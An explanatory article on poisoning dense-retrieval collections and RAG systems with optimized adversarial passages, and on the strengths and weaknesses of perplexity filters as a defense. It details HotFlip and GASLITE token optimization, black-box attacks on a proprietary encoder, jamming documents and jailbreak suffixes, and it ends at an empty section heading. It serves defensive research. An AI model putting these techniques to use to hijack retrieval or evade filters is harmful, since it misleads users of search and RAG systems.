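# Low-perplexity adversarial documents: detecting poisoned text in retrieval systems, and the limits of perplexity filters

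## Text retrieval, poisoned collections and perplexity

A low-perplexity adversarial document is a text that an attacker plants in a searchable collection so that a search system returns it for queries the attacker chooses. Its wording also passes a common statistical test for ordinary prose. The test uses perplexity, a number computed with a language model that rises as a text's wording becomes less probable.

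Poisoning a retrieval collection descends from search-engine optimization, which tries to get a page ranked higher than it deserves. The practice changed when search systems began to compare texts by learned vectors as well as by shared words, because an attacker can use a program to optimize a passage for vector similarity. Passages made this way were at first mostly gibberish, which a limit on perplexity catches. Later methods produce fluent passages, and some attackers need no optimizer because a false statement in plain English can also rank well.

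### How a dense retriever ranks passages

Older search systems score a document by the words it shares with the query, so they miss answers that use different words. A dense retriever avoids this problem by comparing embeddings, which are vectors of several hundred numbers that an encoder computes from each text. The encoder is a neural network, often from the BERT family. Training moves the embedding of a question closer to the embeddings of passages that answer it.

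Most of the computing happens before anyone searches. The operator cuts the documents into passages, of about 100 tokens each in the example that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give (a token is a word or a piece of one), then encodes every passage once and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, the system encodes only the query and looks for the stored vectors that lie closest. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which describes an influential system of this type, measures closeness by the dot product:

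$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_q(q)\cdot E_p(p)$$

Here $E_q$ is the encoder for queries and $E_p$ is the encoder for passages; some systems use one network for both. The retriever sorts the passages by this score and returns the $k$ with the highest scores, called the "top k". Experimenters often use $k = 10$ to match the ten results on a typical first page of a search engine.

Many retrievers use cosine similarity instead, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors and so compares only their directions. The two measures are equal when both vectors have length 1, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose a query has embedding (0.6, 0.8), passage A has the same embedding, and passage B has embedding (3, 0). Cosine similarity ranks A first, 1.0 to 0.6, but the dot product ranks B first, 1.8 to 1.0, because B's vector is longer. An attacker can exploit this. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024)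 attacked nine retrievers in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* and found the dot-product models more vulnerable than the cosine ones.

The encoder processes each passage separately from the query and from other passages. Feeding the query and passage through one network together gives more accurate scores, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that the system would then have to run the network over the whole collection for every query, so in practice it can only re-rank a short list. Separate encoding reduces the computation dense retrieval needs. It also lets anyone who has the encoder and can guess the query compute a passage's score before publishing it. A new passage can be retrieved as soon as the operator has encoded it, without retraining.

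### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model that answers only from its training is sometimes wrong, has no access to private documents and goes out of date. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the model with documents when a user asks a question. In the basic version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the system retrieves the top k passages for the user's query, combines them with the query in a prompt, and passes the prompt to the model. For example, if a user asks what year *The Magic Flute* premiered, the model receives a handful of passages about the opera, followed by an instruction to answer from them and then the question.

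In that basic prompt, a planted passage has the same status as a genuine one. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) distinguishes two conditions the planted passage must meet to do harm. Its embedding must be close enough to the query's for the retriever to return it, and its content must then influence the generated answer, even though genuine passages on the same question usually appear beside it in the prompt. In plain search, where a person reads the results directly, the passage only needs to rank high enough to be seen and carry a readable message.

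### The attacker's position

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) named the attack corpus poisoning in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. The attacker only adds passages to the collection, without changing the retriever or the users' queries. In data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker corrupts the examples from which a model learns. Zhong and colleagues had open platforms such as Wikipedia and Reddit in mind. Ben-Tov and Sharif add open-source documentation, records of customer-service conversations and web pages that the attacker owns.

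A few adversarial passages can be enough to poison a large collection. MS MARCO, a standard test collection of real search queries, holds 8.8 million passages, and several of the experiments in Ben-Tov and Sharif add ten, or one for every 880,000 already there. Adding so few hardly changes any statistic of the whole collection, which is a large part of why defenders examine passages one at a time.

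The attacker does not need to read the collection. The retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the query, so maximizing that similarity is a sensible strategy whatever the other passages contain. Ben-Tov and Sharif assume an attacker who cannot see the other passages.

Experiments differ in how much the attacker knows about the encoder. Ben-Tov and Sharif assume full access to its weights, partly to measure the worst case. They also argue that this assumption is realistic, because many operators use encoders that anyone can download. One small public model, MiniLM-L6, had been downloaded more than 300 million times by February 2025. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit texts to the encoder and see the resulting embeddings, but not the weights. An attacker who knows nothing about the encoder has a much harder task, at least with machine-optimized passages. When Zhong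 and colleagues tested passages built against one retriever on a close relative of it, the passages worked on fewer than 0.5% of queries. On retrievers from other families, they did not work at all.

### One query, a topic, or everything

Attacks differ most in their target queries, the queries for which the attacker wants an adversarial passage returned. The usual measure of success is the top-k rate, the share of target queries with at least one adversarial passage among the first k results.

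An attacker may target a single query whose wording is known in advance. This is easy, because the attacker only has to make one text whose embedding is as close as possible to the query's. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried this on a sample of about 50 MS MARCO queries, and the passage made for each query ranked first on all nine retrievers.

Real users phrase the same question in many ways, so a more useful target is a topic: every query about a public figure, say, or every query that contains a certain trigger word. The attacker has only a sample of such queries and hopes that the passage will also work on the ones not in the sample. A line of algebra shows why this can succeed. The average similarity of a passage $p$ to a set of queries $Q$ is

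$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} E(q)\cdot E(p) \;=\; \Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} E(q)\Big)\cdot E(p)$$

so that, for dot-product scores, a whole set of targets collapses into one, the average of the query embeddings. If the queries lie close together, as queries on one topic tend to, a passage near their average is near all of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif took eight topics, Harry Potter among them, gave the attacker half the queries on each and tested on the other half. With ten passages, the average top-10 rate exceeded 50% on six of the nine retrievers.

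The most ambitious attacker wants a passage returned for any query. Queries on all topics are so scattered that their average is not close to any of them. The attacker can sort a sample of queries into clusters and build one passage per cluster, but even with 100 passages, Ben-Tov and Sharif reached the top 10 for only 5% to 20% of queries on most models. Results depend heavily on the retriever. On Contriever, a popular retriever in this line of research, Zhong and colleagues got into the top 20 for more than 75% of test queries with a single passage, but Ben-Tov and Sharif consider that model too fragile to represent the rest.

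In the single-query experiments, Ben-Tov and Sharif also planted the attacker's message alone, a toxic statement unrelated to the query. It never reached the top ten. The text's embedding has to be moved closer to the query's, and their attack does this by appending a suffix optimized only to improve the rank. The odd wording comes from this suffix.

### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page from a company that distributes open models, defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

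$$\text{PPL}(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Equivalently, one multiplies the probabilities together and takes the $N$th root of the inverse. Each additional token makes the whole text less probable, so without the root, long texts would always look worse than short ones.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.0025. The inverse of the product is 400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 400, about 4.5. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four or five candidates at each step. If the third token is replaced by one that makes no sense there, with a probability of 0.00001, and the other three probabilities stay the same, the inverse of the product becomes 4,000,000 and the perplexity rises tenfold, to about 45.

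The same token raises perplexity much less in a longer text. The replacement made one token 10,000 times less probable, and because perplexity averages over all $N$ tokens, it grows by a factor of $10{,}000^{1/N}$. That factor is 10 for $N = 4$ but only about 1.1 for a passage of 100 tokens, which would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between passages. Twenty such tokens in the same passage would raise the perplexity roughly sixfold.

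Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it, so a perplexity figure means little unless the reference model is also given. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* compares three very simple models trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and applied to the same 1.5 million words from that newspaper. The text has a perplexity of 962 under a model that ignores context, 170 under one that uses the preceding word, and 109 under one that uses the preceding two. Perplexity also depends on the model's training data. Text that was in the training data gets an artificially low value, and text of a very different kind gets a high one, however well written it is.

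Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because perplexity is an average per token and different tokenizers split the same text differently. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compares 19 language models on one set of Wikipedia text and estimates the effect of tokenization at up to 21.6%.

Length also affects perplexity through context. The model has to predict the opening tokens of a text from almost no context, and those tokens make up a larger share of a short passage. Context can matter even in a long text. According to the Hugging Face page, GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model that can process 1,024 tokens at once, gives a standard Wikipedia test set a perplexity of 19.44 when the text is split into separate blocks, and 16.44 when the blocks overlap so that most tokens have more text before them. A sensible defender therefore sets any perplexity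 limit using the same reference model, the same procedure and passages of the same length as the filter will use.

The defender also needs a model that can compute perplexity. The retriever's own encoder often cannot be used, because perplexity is not well defined for BERT-type networks, which do not predict text from left to right.

### Filters and how to score them

A threshold filter computes the perplexity of each passage and rejects those above a fixed value. Its true-positive rate is the share of adversarial passages it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate passages it rejects. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so neither rate is informative on its own. For example, a filter that rejects every passage has a true-positive rate of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100%.

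Researchers set the perplexity threshold in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Ben-Tov and Sharif set it at the highest perplexity among the legitimate passages, so the false-positive rate on those passages is zero, and then test which attacks still get past the filter. Zhang and colleagues set it to catch 80% of the adversarial passages and then count how many legitimate passages it also flags.

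The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial passage has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting half, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two adversarial passages have perplexities of 900 and 60, and three legitimate ones have 20, 40 and 80. A threshold of 100 flags half the adversarial passages and no legitimate ones. A threshold of 50 flags both adversarial passages and a third of the legitimate ones. The adversarial passage has the higher perplexity in five of the six possible adversarial-legitimate pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

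### The argument for a perplexity filter

An optimizer that picks tokens for their effect on an embedding, without checking whether they follow from one another, produces improbable text. Legitimate passages are mostly human-written prose, which a language model predicts fairly well. The two groups should therefore fall into different ranges of perplexity, and a perplexity filter with a threshold between them would remove the poisoned text and keep the rest.

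Zhong and colleagues made this argument in the paper that introduced corpus poisoning, using GPT-2 as the reference model, and thought detection would be easy. The argument assumes that the attacker's text has high perplexity and that everyone else's has low perplexity, and either assumption can fail while the other holds. Zhong and colleagues already had doubts about the first, writing that a future adversary might evade detection by building a preference for natural language into the attack.

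## Why token substitution produces improbable text

Zhong and colleagues adapted their optimizer from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which described a quick way to find the single character in a text whose change would most mislead a classifier. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" in a news item about the centenary of Soweto switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology. Zhong and colleagues kept the search method but applied it to whole tokens, looking for the replacements that most raise a passage's similarity to the target queries.

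### Estimating what a replacement would gain

Write $\bar q$ for the average embedding of the attacker's sample of target queries. For dot-product scores, the average similarity of a passage $a$ to those queries is then

$$S(a) = \bar q\cdot E_p(a)$$

and the attacker looks for the sequence of tokens that makes $S(a)$ as large as possible. Tokens make this awkward. The brightness of a pixel can rise by a hair, but a token is either one word or another, with nothing in between. A passage of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow 1.5 million different single replacements, and measuring the effect of each would take a separate run of the encoder.

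HotFlip avoids nearly all of those runs with some calculus. An encoder begins by looking up a fixed vector for each token, its input vector (as distinct from the embedding of the whole passage, which comes out at the other end). Input vectors are continuous quantities even though tokens are not, so one can work out how $S$ would respond if the input vector at some position moved slightly. That response is the gradient, and a single backward pass through the network yields it. If $S$ changed in a straight line between the old token $t$ and a new token $t'$, the gain from the swap would be

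$$\Delta S \approx (e_{t'} - e_t)\cdot\nabla_{e_t}S(a)$$

where $e_t$ and $e_{t'}$ are the two input vectors. Multiplying the gradient by the table of input vectors gives this estimate for the entire vocabulary at once.

The estimate is rough because two tokens can lie far apart and $S$ is not linear. Zhong and colleagues therefore use it only to shortlist tokens. They run the encoder on the passage with each shortlisted token in place and keep the token that gives the highest similarity. Then they repeat the process at another randomly chosen position.

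The adversarial passages are 50 tokens long and start as random passages from the collection. The procedure runs for 5,000 steps, so each position is considered for substitution about 100 times on average, and little of the original wording is likely to survive.

### A worked example

Suppose the target queries are about basketball rookies, and the passage under attack contains the words "The player retired in June". The search is testing replacements for "June". The gradient at that position is (2, 1), and the vocabulary has five tokens, including the word fragment "-ball". The numbers below are invented. The last column gives the probability a language model assigns to each token after "The player retired in".

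| Token | Input vector | Estimated gain | Measured gain | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June (current) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2004 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | not shortlisted | 0.04 |
| Chicago | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| rookie | (0.9, 0.6) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.000002 |
| -ball | (0.8, 0.9) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.000001 |

For "rookie", the estimate is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2 + (0.6 − 0.2) × 1 = 2.0. The fragment has the highest estimate, but "rookie" gains the most when the encoder is run, so the passage now reads "The player retired in rookie". A writer trying to raise the passage's retrieval score would have chosen "Chicago", which fits the sentence, names a city with a basketball team and gains 0.6. The search chooses "rookie" because it gains 1.5, and does not use the last column.

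The new token is 25,000 times less probable than the old one. In a passage of 50 tokens, that raises the perplexity by only about 22%. But 25 replacements of the same kind would multiply the original perplexity by about 158.

With a real vocabulary, the sensible candidates are even more outnumbered. If 20 of 30,000 tokens would fit at a given position, and a token's gain had nothing to do with whether it fits, the winner would fit only once in 1,500 steps on average. In practice, gain and fit are loosely related, because words on the topic of the queries tend to score well and some of them also suit the sentence. For a group of questions about the NBA, Zhong and colleagues obtained a passage that includes "enhance draftity rich dionual 750 harta pour bracelet rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull". "Rookie" and "russell", the surname of a famous player, belong to the topic, but the tokens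 around them do not, and some of those are not words.

### Where the improbability comes from

Several things go wrong in that passage at once, and they have different causes.

The formula for $S$ has no term for grammar or word order. The encoder does register order, but a scrambled passage that scores slightly higher than a grammatical one still wins. An extreme case comes from Zhong and colleagues, who also tried to optimize passages for BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. The optimizer produced passages that repeated a single token, such as "what" fifty times over. (They did not reach the top 20 for any query.)

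When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied their method to whole words, they needed to constrain the substitutions. They required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech, and they left function words such as "the" alone. Under those rules, with one or two replacements per text, they could mislead a sentiment classifier on only 41 test sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Classifiers are not retrievers, and two replacements are far fewer than 5,000 steps, but the result gives some idea of how much these rules restrict an attacker. Zhong and colleagues describe no such rules.

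Fragments such as "draftity" arise because a tokenizer's vocabulary includes pieces of words, which it uses to spell out rare ones. In ordinary text, a piece like "-ity" follows a stem that it completes, but the optimizer can put it after any token. This can produce nonwords that hardly ever appear in a reference model's training data.

Fragments also cause the attacker trouble, because the optimizer works on tokens but the attacker has to publish text, which the operator's tokenizer splits again. If the optimizer has chosen "un" followed by "happy", the published text reads "unhappy", and a tokenizer with a single token for that word will use it. The encoder then receives a different sequence from the one that scored well. In their tests, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this was the main reason Zhong and colleagues' method did badly on some retrievers. With a passage made for one known query,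 the method reached the top ten for 100% of queries on four of the nine retrievers, but for only 27% on GTR-T5 and 35% on E5.

An odd token also lowers the probability of what comes after it, because a language model predicts each token from the ones before. Suppose the example passage goes on with "after ten seasons". The word "after" might have a probability of 0.1 following "retired in June" but only 0.005 following "retired in rookie", even though the word itself is unchanged. With this further factor of 20, the single replacement raises the perplexity of the 50-token passage by about 30% instead of 22%. If most tokens in a passage are odd, a model can predict hardly any token from its context.

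These causes explain why the search is free to produce nonsense, and the encoder's training explains why nonsense scores so well. Training on human-written text shapes the embeddings of ordinary passages but does little to determine where the embedding of a random-looking string will fall. There are so many such strings that some of their embeddings fall very close to that of any given query.

An encoder can rate gibberish as more similar to a query than a passage that repeats the query. Ben-Tov and Sharif took a fixed toxic message and added either copies of the user's query or a suffix from their own optimizer, GASLITE. On MiniLM, a retriever that uses cosine similarity, the passage with the copied query had an average similarity of 0.62 to that query, and the passage with the optimized suffix had 0.97.

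Such passages also usually fail on other encoders, which fits the same explanation. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, built passages against each of seven retrievers and tested them on the other six. Most of the success rates were 0.0%. Because all seven are working retrievers, they must give high scores to broadly the same ordinary passages for a given question, but they evidently score gibberish differently, presumably because nothing in their training made those scores match. Li and colleagues offer the narrower guess that the models' input vectors differ too much for a sequence tuned to one model to work on another.

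### Counting the fluent strings

A short calculation shows how unlikely an unconstrained search is to end in fluent text by accident. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 30 tokens is

$$30{,}000^{30} \approx 10^{134}$$

We count text as fluent here if its perplexity is 20 or less. A fluent 30-token string then has a probability of at least $20^{-30}$, or about $10^{-39}$, under the reference model. Because the probabilities of all 30-token strings add up to 1, no more than about $10^{39}$ of them can be fluent. Fluent strings therefore make up at most one in $10^{95}$ of all 30-token strings.

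The exact cut-off hardly matters. A much more tolerant limit of 200 admits at most $10^{69}$ strings, which is still only one in $10^{65}$.

These fractions are not the odds that an optimizer will produce a fluent passage, because it does not draw strings at random. It begins from real text and favours words on the topic. But the search would end on a fluent string only if the best-scoring token were a natural continuation at nearly all 30 positions, and nothing in $S$ favours such tokens. The search also finds high-scoring strings almost as well without real text to start from. When Zhong and colleagues began from 50 blank placeholder tokens, the top-20 rate of ten passages on Contriever fell only from 98.1% to 95.8%.

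Fluent strings are a minute share of the total, but $10^{39}$ out of $10^{134}$ is still an enormous number, and the count does not rule out that some of them also rank highly. An attacker who searched only among fluent strings might find one, and Ben-Tov and Sharif have built variants of GASLITE that try to. High perplexity is a by-product of searching without a fluency constraint, and a passage can rank highly without it, which limits what a perplexity filter can catch.

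### How well the attacks work

Zhong and colleagues built their passages from the training questions of Natural Questions, a dataset of real search questions with answers in Wikipedia, and tested them on about 3,500 questions that the optimizer had not used. The dataset includes 2.7 million passages. Li and colleagues later reran the same code, with five random seeds for one and ten passages and a single run for fifty. Each table cell gives the top-20 rate in percent that Zhong and colleagues reported, followed by the rate from the rerun. Contriever-ms is Contriever after further training on MS MARCO. The two DPR models and ANCE were also trained on questions paired with passages, but Contriever was not.

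| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 / 80.1 | 98.1 / 97.2 | 99.4 / 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 / 48.4 | 52.5 / 84.0 | 80.9 / 96.0 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 18.8 / 7.0 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.6 / 7.0 | 28.3 / 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 / 1.0 | 14.7 / 14.3 | 34.3 / 34.5 |

Most of the figures in the repetition agree fairly well with the original. The exception is Contriever-ms, where one passage reached 48.4% of questions in the repetition and 0.5% in the original. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error, and wrote to ask but got no reply. However, the rest of the row is also much lower in the original, which an error in one cell would not explain, so some difference in set-up seems more likely.

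These attacks target questions of every kind, which is the hardest case, and they need many passages against retrievers outside the Contriever family. With 500 passages, Zhong and colleagues reached the top 20 for at least half the questions on every retriever in the table. Passages made for Contriever also worked on collections they were not designed for. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of queries in a financial question set and 69.6% in a collection of debating arguments.

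Gibberish conveys nothing to a reader, so Zhong and colleagues also tried fixing a conspiracy slogan at the start of the passage and optimizing only the tokens after it. On Contriever, the top-20 rate fell from 84.2% to 11.7% for a single passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% for ten. The slogan takes up part of the passage and shifts the embedding, and the remaining tokens have to offset that shift.

Computing time limited the early method. When Li and colleagues ran the original code, it took about four hours on one graphics processor to make a single 50-token passage. The code computed a gradient for every query in a batch and summed the gradients. Li and colleagues instead computed one gradient for the average of the query embeddings, which is equivalent for dot-product scores. Together with better batching, this cut the time to 15 minutes per passage, so ten passages took two and a half hours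 instead of forty. Success rates stayed close to those of the original code, but results with a single passage varied much more from run to run.

The faster code also let Li and colleagues drop the assumption that the attacker has a sample of users' queries. They instead targeted the average embeddings of groups of passages in the collection. On Contriever and Contriever-ms, adding passages equal to 0.01% of the collection produced a top-20 rate above 80%. That is about one passage in their smaller collection of 8,674 documents. The same attack had almost no effect on the DPR models or on Dragon+, the most advanced retriever in the study. Li and colleagues see a general trend of HotFlip being less effective against more recent retrievers.

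That trend may be partly due to HotFlip's weakness as an optimizer. Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE works on the same principle, with three changes. It replaces tokens at several positions for each gradient it computes, which saves time. It averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the text, which makes the estimate less dependent on the exact current wording. It also discards any candidate whose tokens would change when the published text is tokenized again. Leaving out any one of these changes lowered the attack's success by 5% to 16%.

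In the tests on eight topics, GASLITE did at least 1.4 times as well as the method of Zhong and colleagues on all nine retrievers, and at least one of its ten passages was in the top 100 for nearly every query. Ben-Tov and Sharif also worked out how well an ideal attack would do if its embeddings lay exactly at the averages of the query clusters. GASLITE achieved most of that ideal success on every model, so its failures come mainly from how widely the queries are spread and only partly from the search. Results were similar on three more recent encoders, two of them built on large language models. On these, GASLITE reached the top ten every time for single known queries, and for topics only Stella, the largest of the three, was slightly harder to attack than average.

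To do harm in a system that generates answers, an adversarial passage must rank high enough to be retrieved and must also influence the answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested both conditions in OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that retrieves passages for a language model. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books and added ten adversarial passages disparaging Harry Potter, which they reused from the earlier experiment and had built from MS MARCO queries. The application split the text into chunks, often joining part of an adversarial passage to part of a novel. Even so, the three passages it retrieved included at least one adversarial passage for 65% of 20 test questions, and 35% of the answers took a negative view of Harry Potter. Without the optimized suffix, the disparaging message achieved only 5% and 0%.

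All of these attacks need the encoder's weights to compute a gradient. In *TROPT*, a software framework that collects many text optimizers, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) tried an attack that does not need the weights on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. OpenAI keeps this encoder's weights private but returns the embedding of any text a customer submits. The attack, a random search, repeatedly changes a few neighbouring tokens, requests the new embedding and keeps the change if the similarity has increased. Ben-Tov and Sharif built ten passages from 61 queries about Harry Potter, added them to MS MARCO and tested them on 62 other Harry Potter queries. They did the same with GASLITE on E5, whose weights are public. The top-10 rates on the two encoders were between 72% and 76%.

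The experiment covers only one topic and one proprietary encoder, and Ben-Tov and Sharif present it as a small proof of concept. It does show that keeping an encoder's weights secret is not enough to protect it if anyone can buy its embeddings. This attack uses random search instead of HotFlip, but it also optimizes only for similarity, so nothing in its objective favors fluent text.

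## What a perplexity threshold catches, and how surrounding text hides a suffix

Researchers used perplexity filters to screen what users type into chatbots before applying them to retrieval. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In 2023 a new kind appeared, in which an optimizer much like HotFlip appends about 20 tokens of gibberish to a plain request. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated some 1,400 of these prompts and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

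A perplexity threshold that catches the attacks also flags some ordinary prompts. Alon and Kamfonas collected about 175,000 of them, and some had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or foreign words. A small classifier that used both perplexity and the number of tokens caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. On a measure that counts missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, it scored 99.1% on these attacks, against 91.6% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, because those read like normal text.

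Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a simple perplexity threshold on five language models, using each model to score its own prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. At most 1% of the prompts with a suffix got through, but the filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions from another dataset. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many for a filter that simply refuses flagged prompts, and suggested sending those prompts to other checks.

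### Screening passages instead of prompts

Perplexity filtering is in some ways easier for a document collection than for chat messages. Passages are longer and vary less in length, so there are fewer very short texts to cause false alarms. The operator can also set the threshold using plenty of ordinary passages from the same collection.

Mistakes are harder to notice when a filter screens a collection instead of prompts, though. A user whose prompt is wrongly refused can rephrase it, but if a filter wrongly drops a page from an index, neither its author nor the people searching for it are likely to find out. Screening a collection can also take more computation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that screening a prompt may need no extra computation, because the model already calculates the token probabilities. An operator who screens a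 collection has to run a reference model over every passage.

An attacker who poisons a collection also has more freedom, because they write the whole passage and can decide how much ordinary text to put around an optimized suffix. A filter that scores the whole passage then averages the suffix's perplexity with that of the ordinary text.

### How large the gap is

The clearest evidence for a threshold comes from Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Controlled Generation of Natural Adversarial Documents for Stealthy Retrieval Poisoning*, an earlier version of the *Adversarial Decoding* paper. Under GPT-2, 99% of MS MARCO documents had a perplexity below 220, while the lowest value for a HotFlip passage was 1,308. A threshold between these values would have rejected every HotFlip passage and at most 1% of the real documents.

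The minimum perplexity of 1,308 probably comes from a small number of adversarial passages. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many they measured, but they used ten trigger words and made one passage for each. If 26% of all HotFlip passages had perplexities below 220, a sample of ten would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The true share is unlikely to be that high, because the minimum was so far above 220, but ten passages are too few to establish that HotFlip passages below 220 are rare.

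The passages were also limited to 32 tokens, and short texts tend to have higher perplexity because their opening tokens have little context. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives four-word examples, also scored under GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and "This film is bad" has 237. A single typing error, "This film is goodd", raises the first to 1,045.

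Length could therefore explain part of the gap, but a rough calculation suggests only a small part. Suppose the first ten tokens of an ordinary text have an average negative log-probability of 5, and the later ones 3. A text of 32 tokens then has a perplexity of about 38, and one of 100 tokens about 25, so the shorter text scores 1.5 times as high. But 1,308 is about six times 220. For length alone to produce that gap, each of the first ten tokens would have to be over 4,000 times less probable than the later ones.

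Zhang and colleagues also generated passages with a method that favors fluent text, under the same 32-token limit, and their GPT-2 perplexity fell within the range of the real documents. Shortness alone evidently does not raise a text's perplexity to 1,308. Cutting real documents to 32 tokens and scoring them would show how much shortness contributes.

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) reports a perplexity gap for a different attack, called jamming. The attacker plants a "blocker" document that makes a retrieval-augmented system decline to answer a question. Each blocker is a copy of the query followed by 50 optimized tokens. The copied query gets the document retrieved, and a random search chooses the 50 tokens to bring the system's answer closer to a refusal. The search draws common tokens more often than rare ones, but the result is still improbable because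 the tokens are in a random order. Under Llama-2-7b, the blockers had a mean perplexity of 290.64, compared with 15.93 for the clean documents.

This comparison used about 680 blockers from only 50 queries. The 250 clean documents were the five that the retriever returned for each query, so an estimated false-positive rate of 1% would depend on two or three documents. Shafran and colleagues report an AUC of 0.05, which would mean that blockers nearly always have lower perplexity than clean documents. The mean perplexities show the opposite, so the AUC is presumably 0.95 with the direction reversed. If so, the clean document has the higher perplexity in about one in twenty pairs of a blocker and a clean document.

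Means also hide the extreme values that matter most to a filter. Under the same Llama model, *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1 for 495 clean passages from Natural Questions, the dataset Shafran and colleagues used. Because perplexity cannot fall below 1, a standard deviation that large means a few passages score very high. One passage at 2,280 and 494 at 24.5 would give nearly these figures.

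The gap is sometimes narrower. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 100 clean documents from FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers, and 100 malicious documents generated by its own attack. The clean documents averaged 46.6 and the malicious ones 154.1, so a filter with a threshold of 220 would have let the average malicious document through.

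### Choosing the threshold

One option is to set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of legitimate texts, as Jain and colleagues did with prompts and Ben-Tov and Sharif did with passages. This gives few false positives on new texts from the same source. With $n$ reference texts and one new one, each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to have the highest perplexity, so the new text exceeds the threshold with probability $1/(n+1)$, or about 0.1% for 1,000 reference texts. This guarantee does not hold for texts from other sources, which is why Jain and colleagues flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions.

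This rule is weak because a single outlier sets the threshold. Suppose 999 of 1,000 reference passages have a perplexity below 400, and the last, a badly scanned table, scores 5,000. The threshold is then 5,000, so a HotFlip passage at 1,308 passes. A larger reference set makes this worse because it is more likely to contain such a table.

Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile avoids the problem. In the same example, the 99th percentile is below 400 and would stay there even if the table's perplexity were five million. But the defender loses about 1% of legitimate passages whether or not anyone is attacking, which adds up to many passages in a large collection.

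Whether a perplexity filter appears to work can depend on its threshold. *Someone Hid It* (2026) reports an attack that raises the perplexity of every document it alters. In collections of about 50,000 documents, no altered document exceeded the highest perplexity in the original collection, and most stayed below the 100th highest. The paper concludes that perplexity detection is ineffective against the attack. But a threshold at the 100th highest would reject only the top 0.2% of the original documents. A threshold at the 99th percentile would reject about 500 of them, and the paper's comparison does not show how many altered documents it would catch.

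Some defenders borrow a perplexity threshold, as *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) does. It uses a GPT-2 threshold of 200 because the HotFlip passages of Zhang and colleagues all scored above 1,000 on MS MARCO. This threshold is reasonable for the same kind of attack and similar documents, but the average malicious document in the FiQA test would score below 200 and go undetected.

A defender can also set the threshold using texts known to be safe, as Shafran and colleagues describe. This prevents an attacker from influencing the threshold, but the trusted texts may differ from those the filter screens. For example, a threshold based on edited encyclopedia articles will probably reject too many forum posts.

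Sampling from the collection gives a better match but may pick up adversarial passages. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) sample this way for RAGuard, the defense they present in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*. They take 1,000 random texts from the database after the attacker has poisoned it. In their experiment on Natural Questions, the attacker adds five texts for each of 100 queries to a database of about 2.7 million, so a sample of 1,000 usually contains no poisoned text. The method is riskier in a small collection. If 5% of the sample is gibberish, a threshold at the 97.5th percentile will fall among the gibberish, and the filter will let much of it through.

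### How ordinary text hides a suffix

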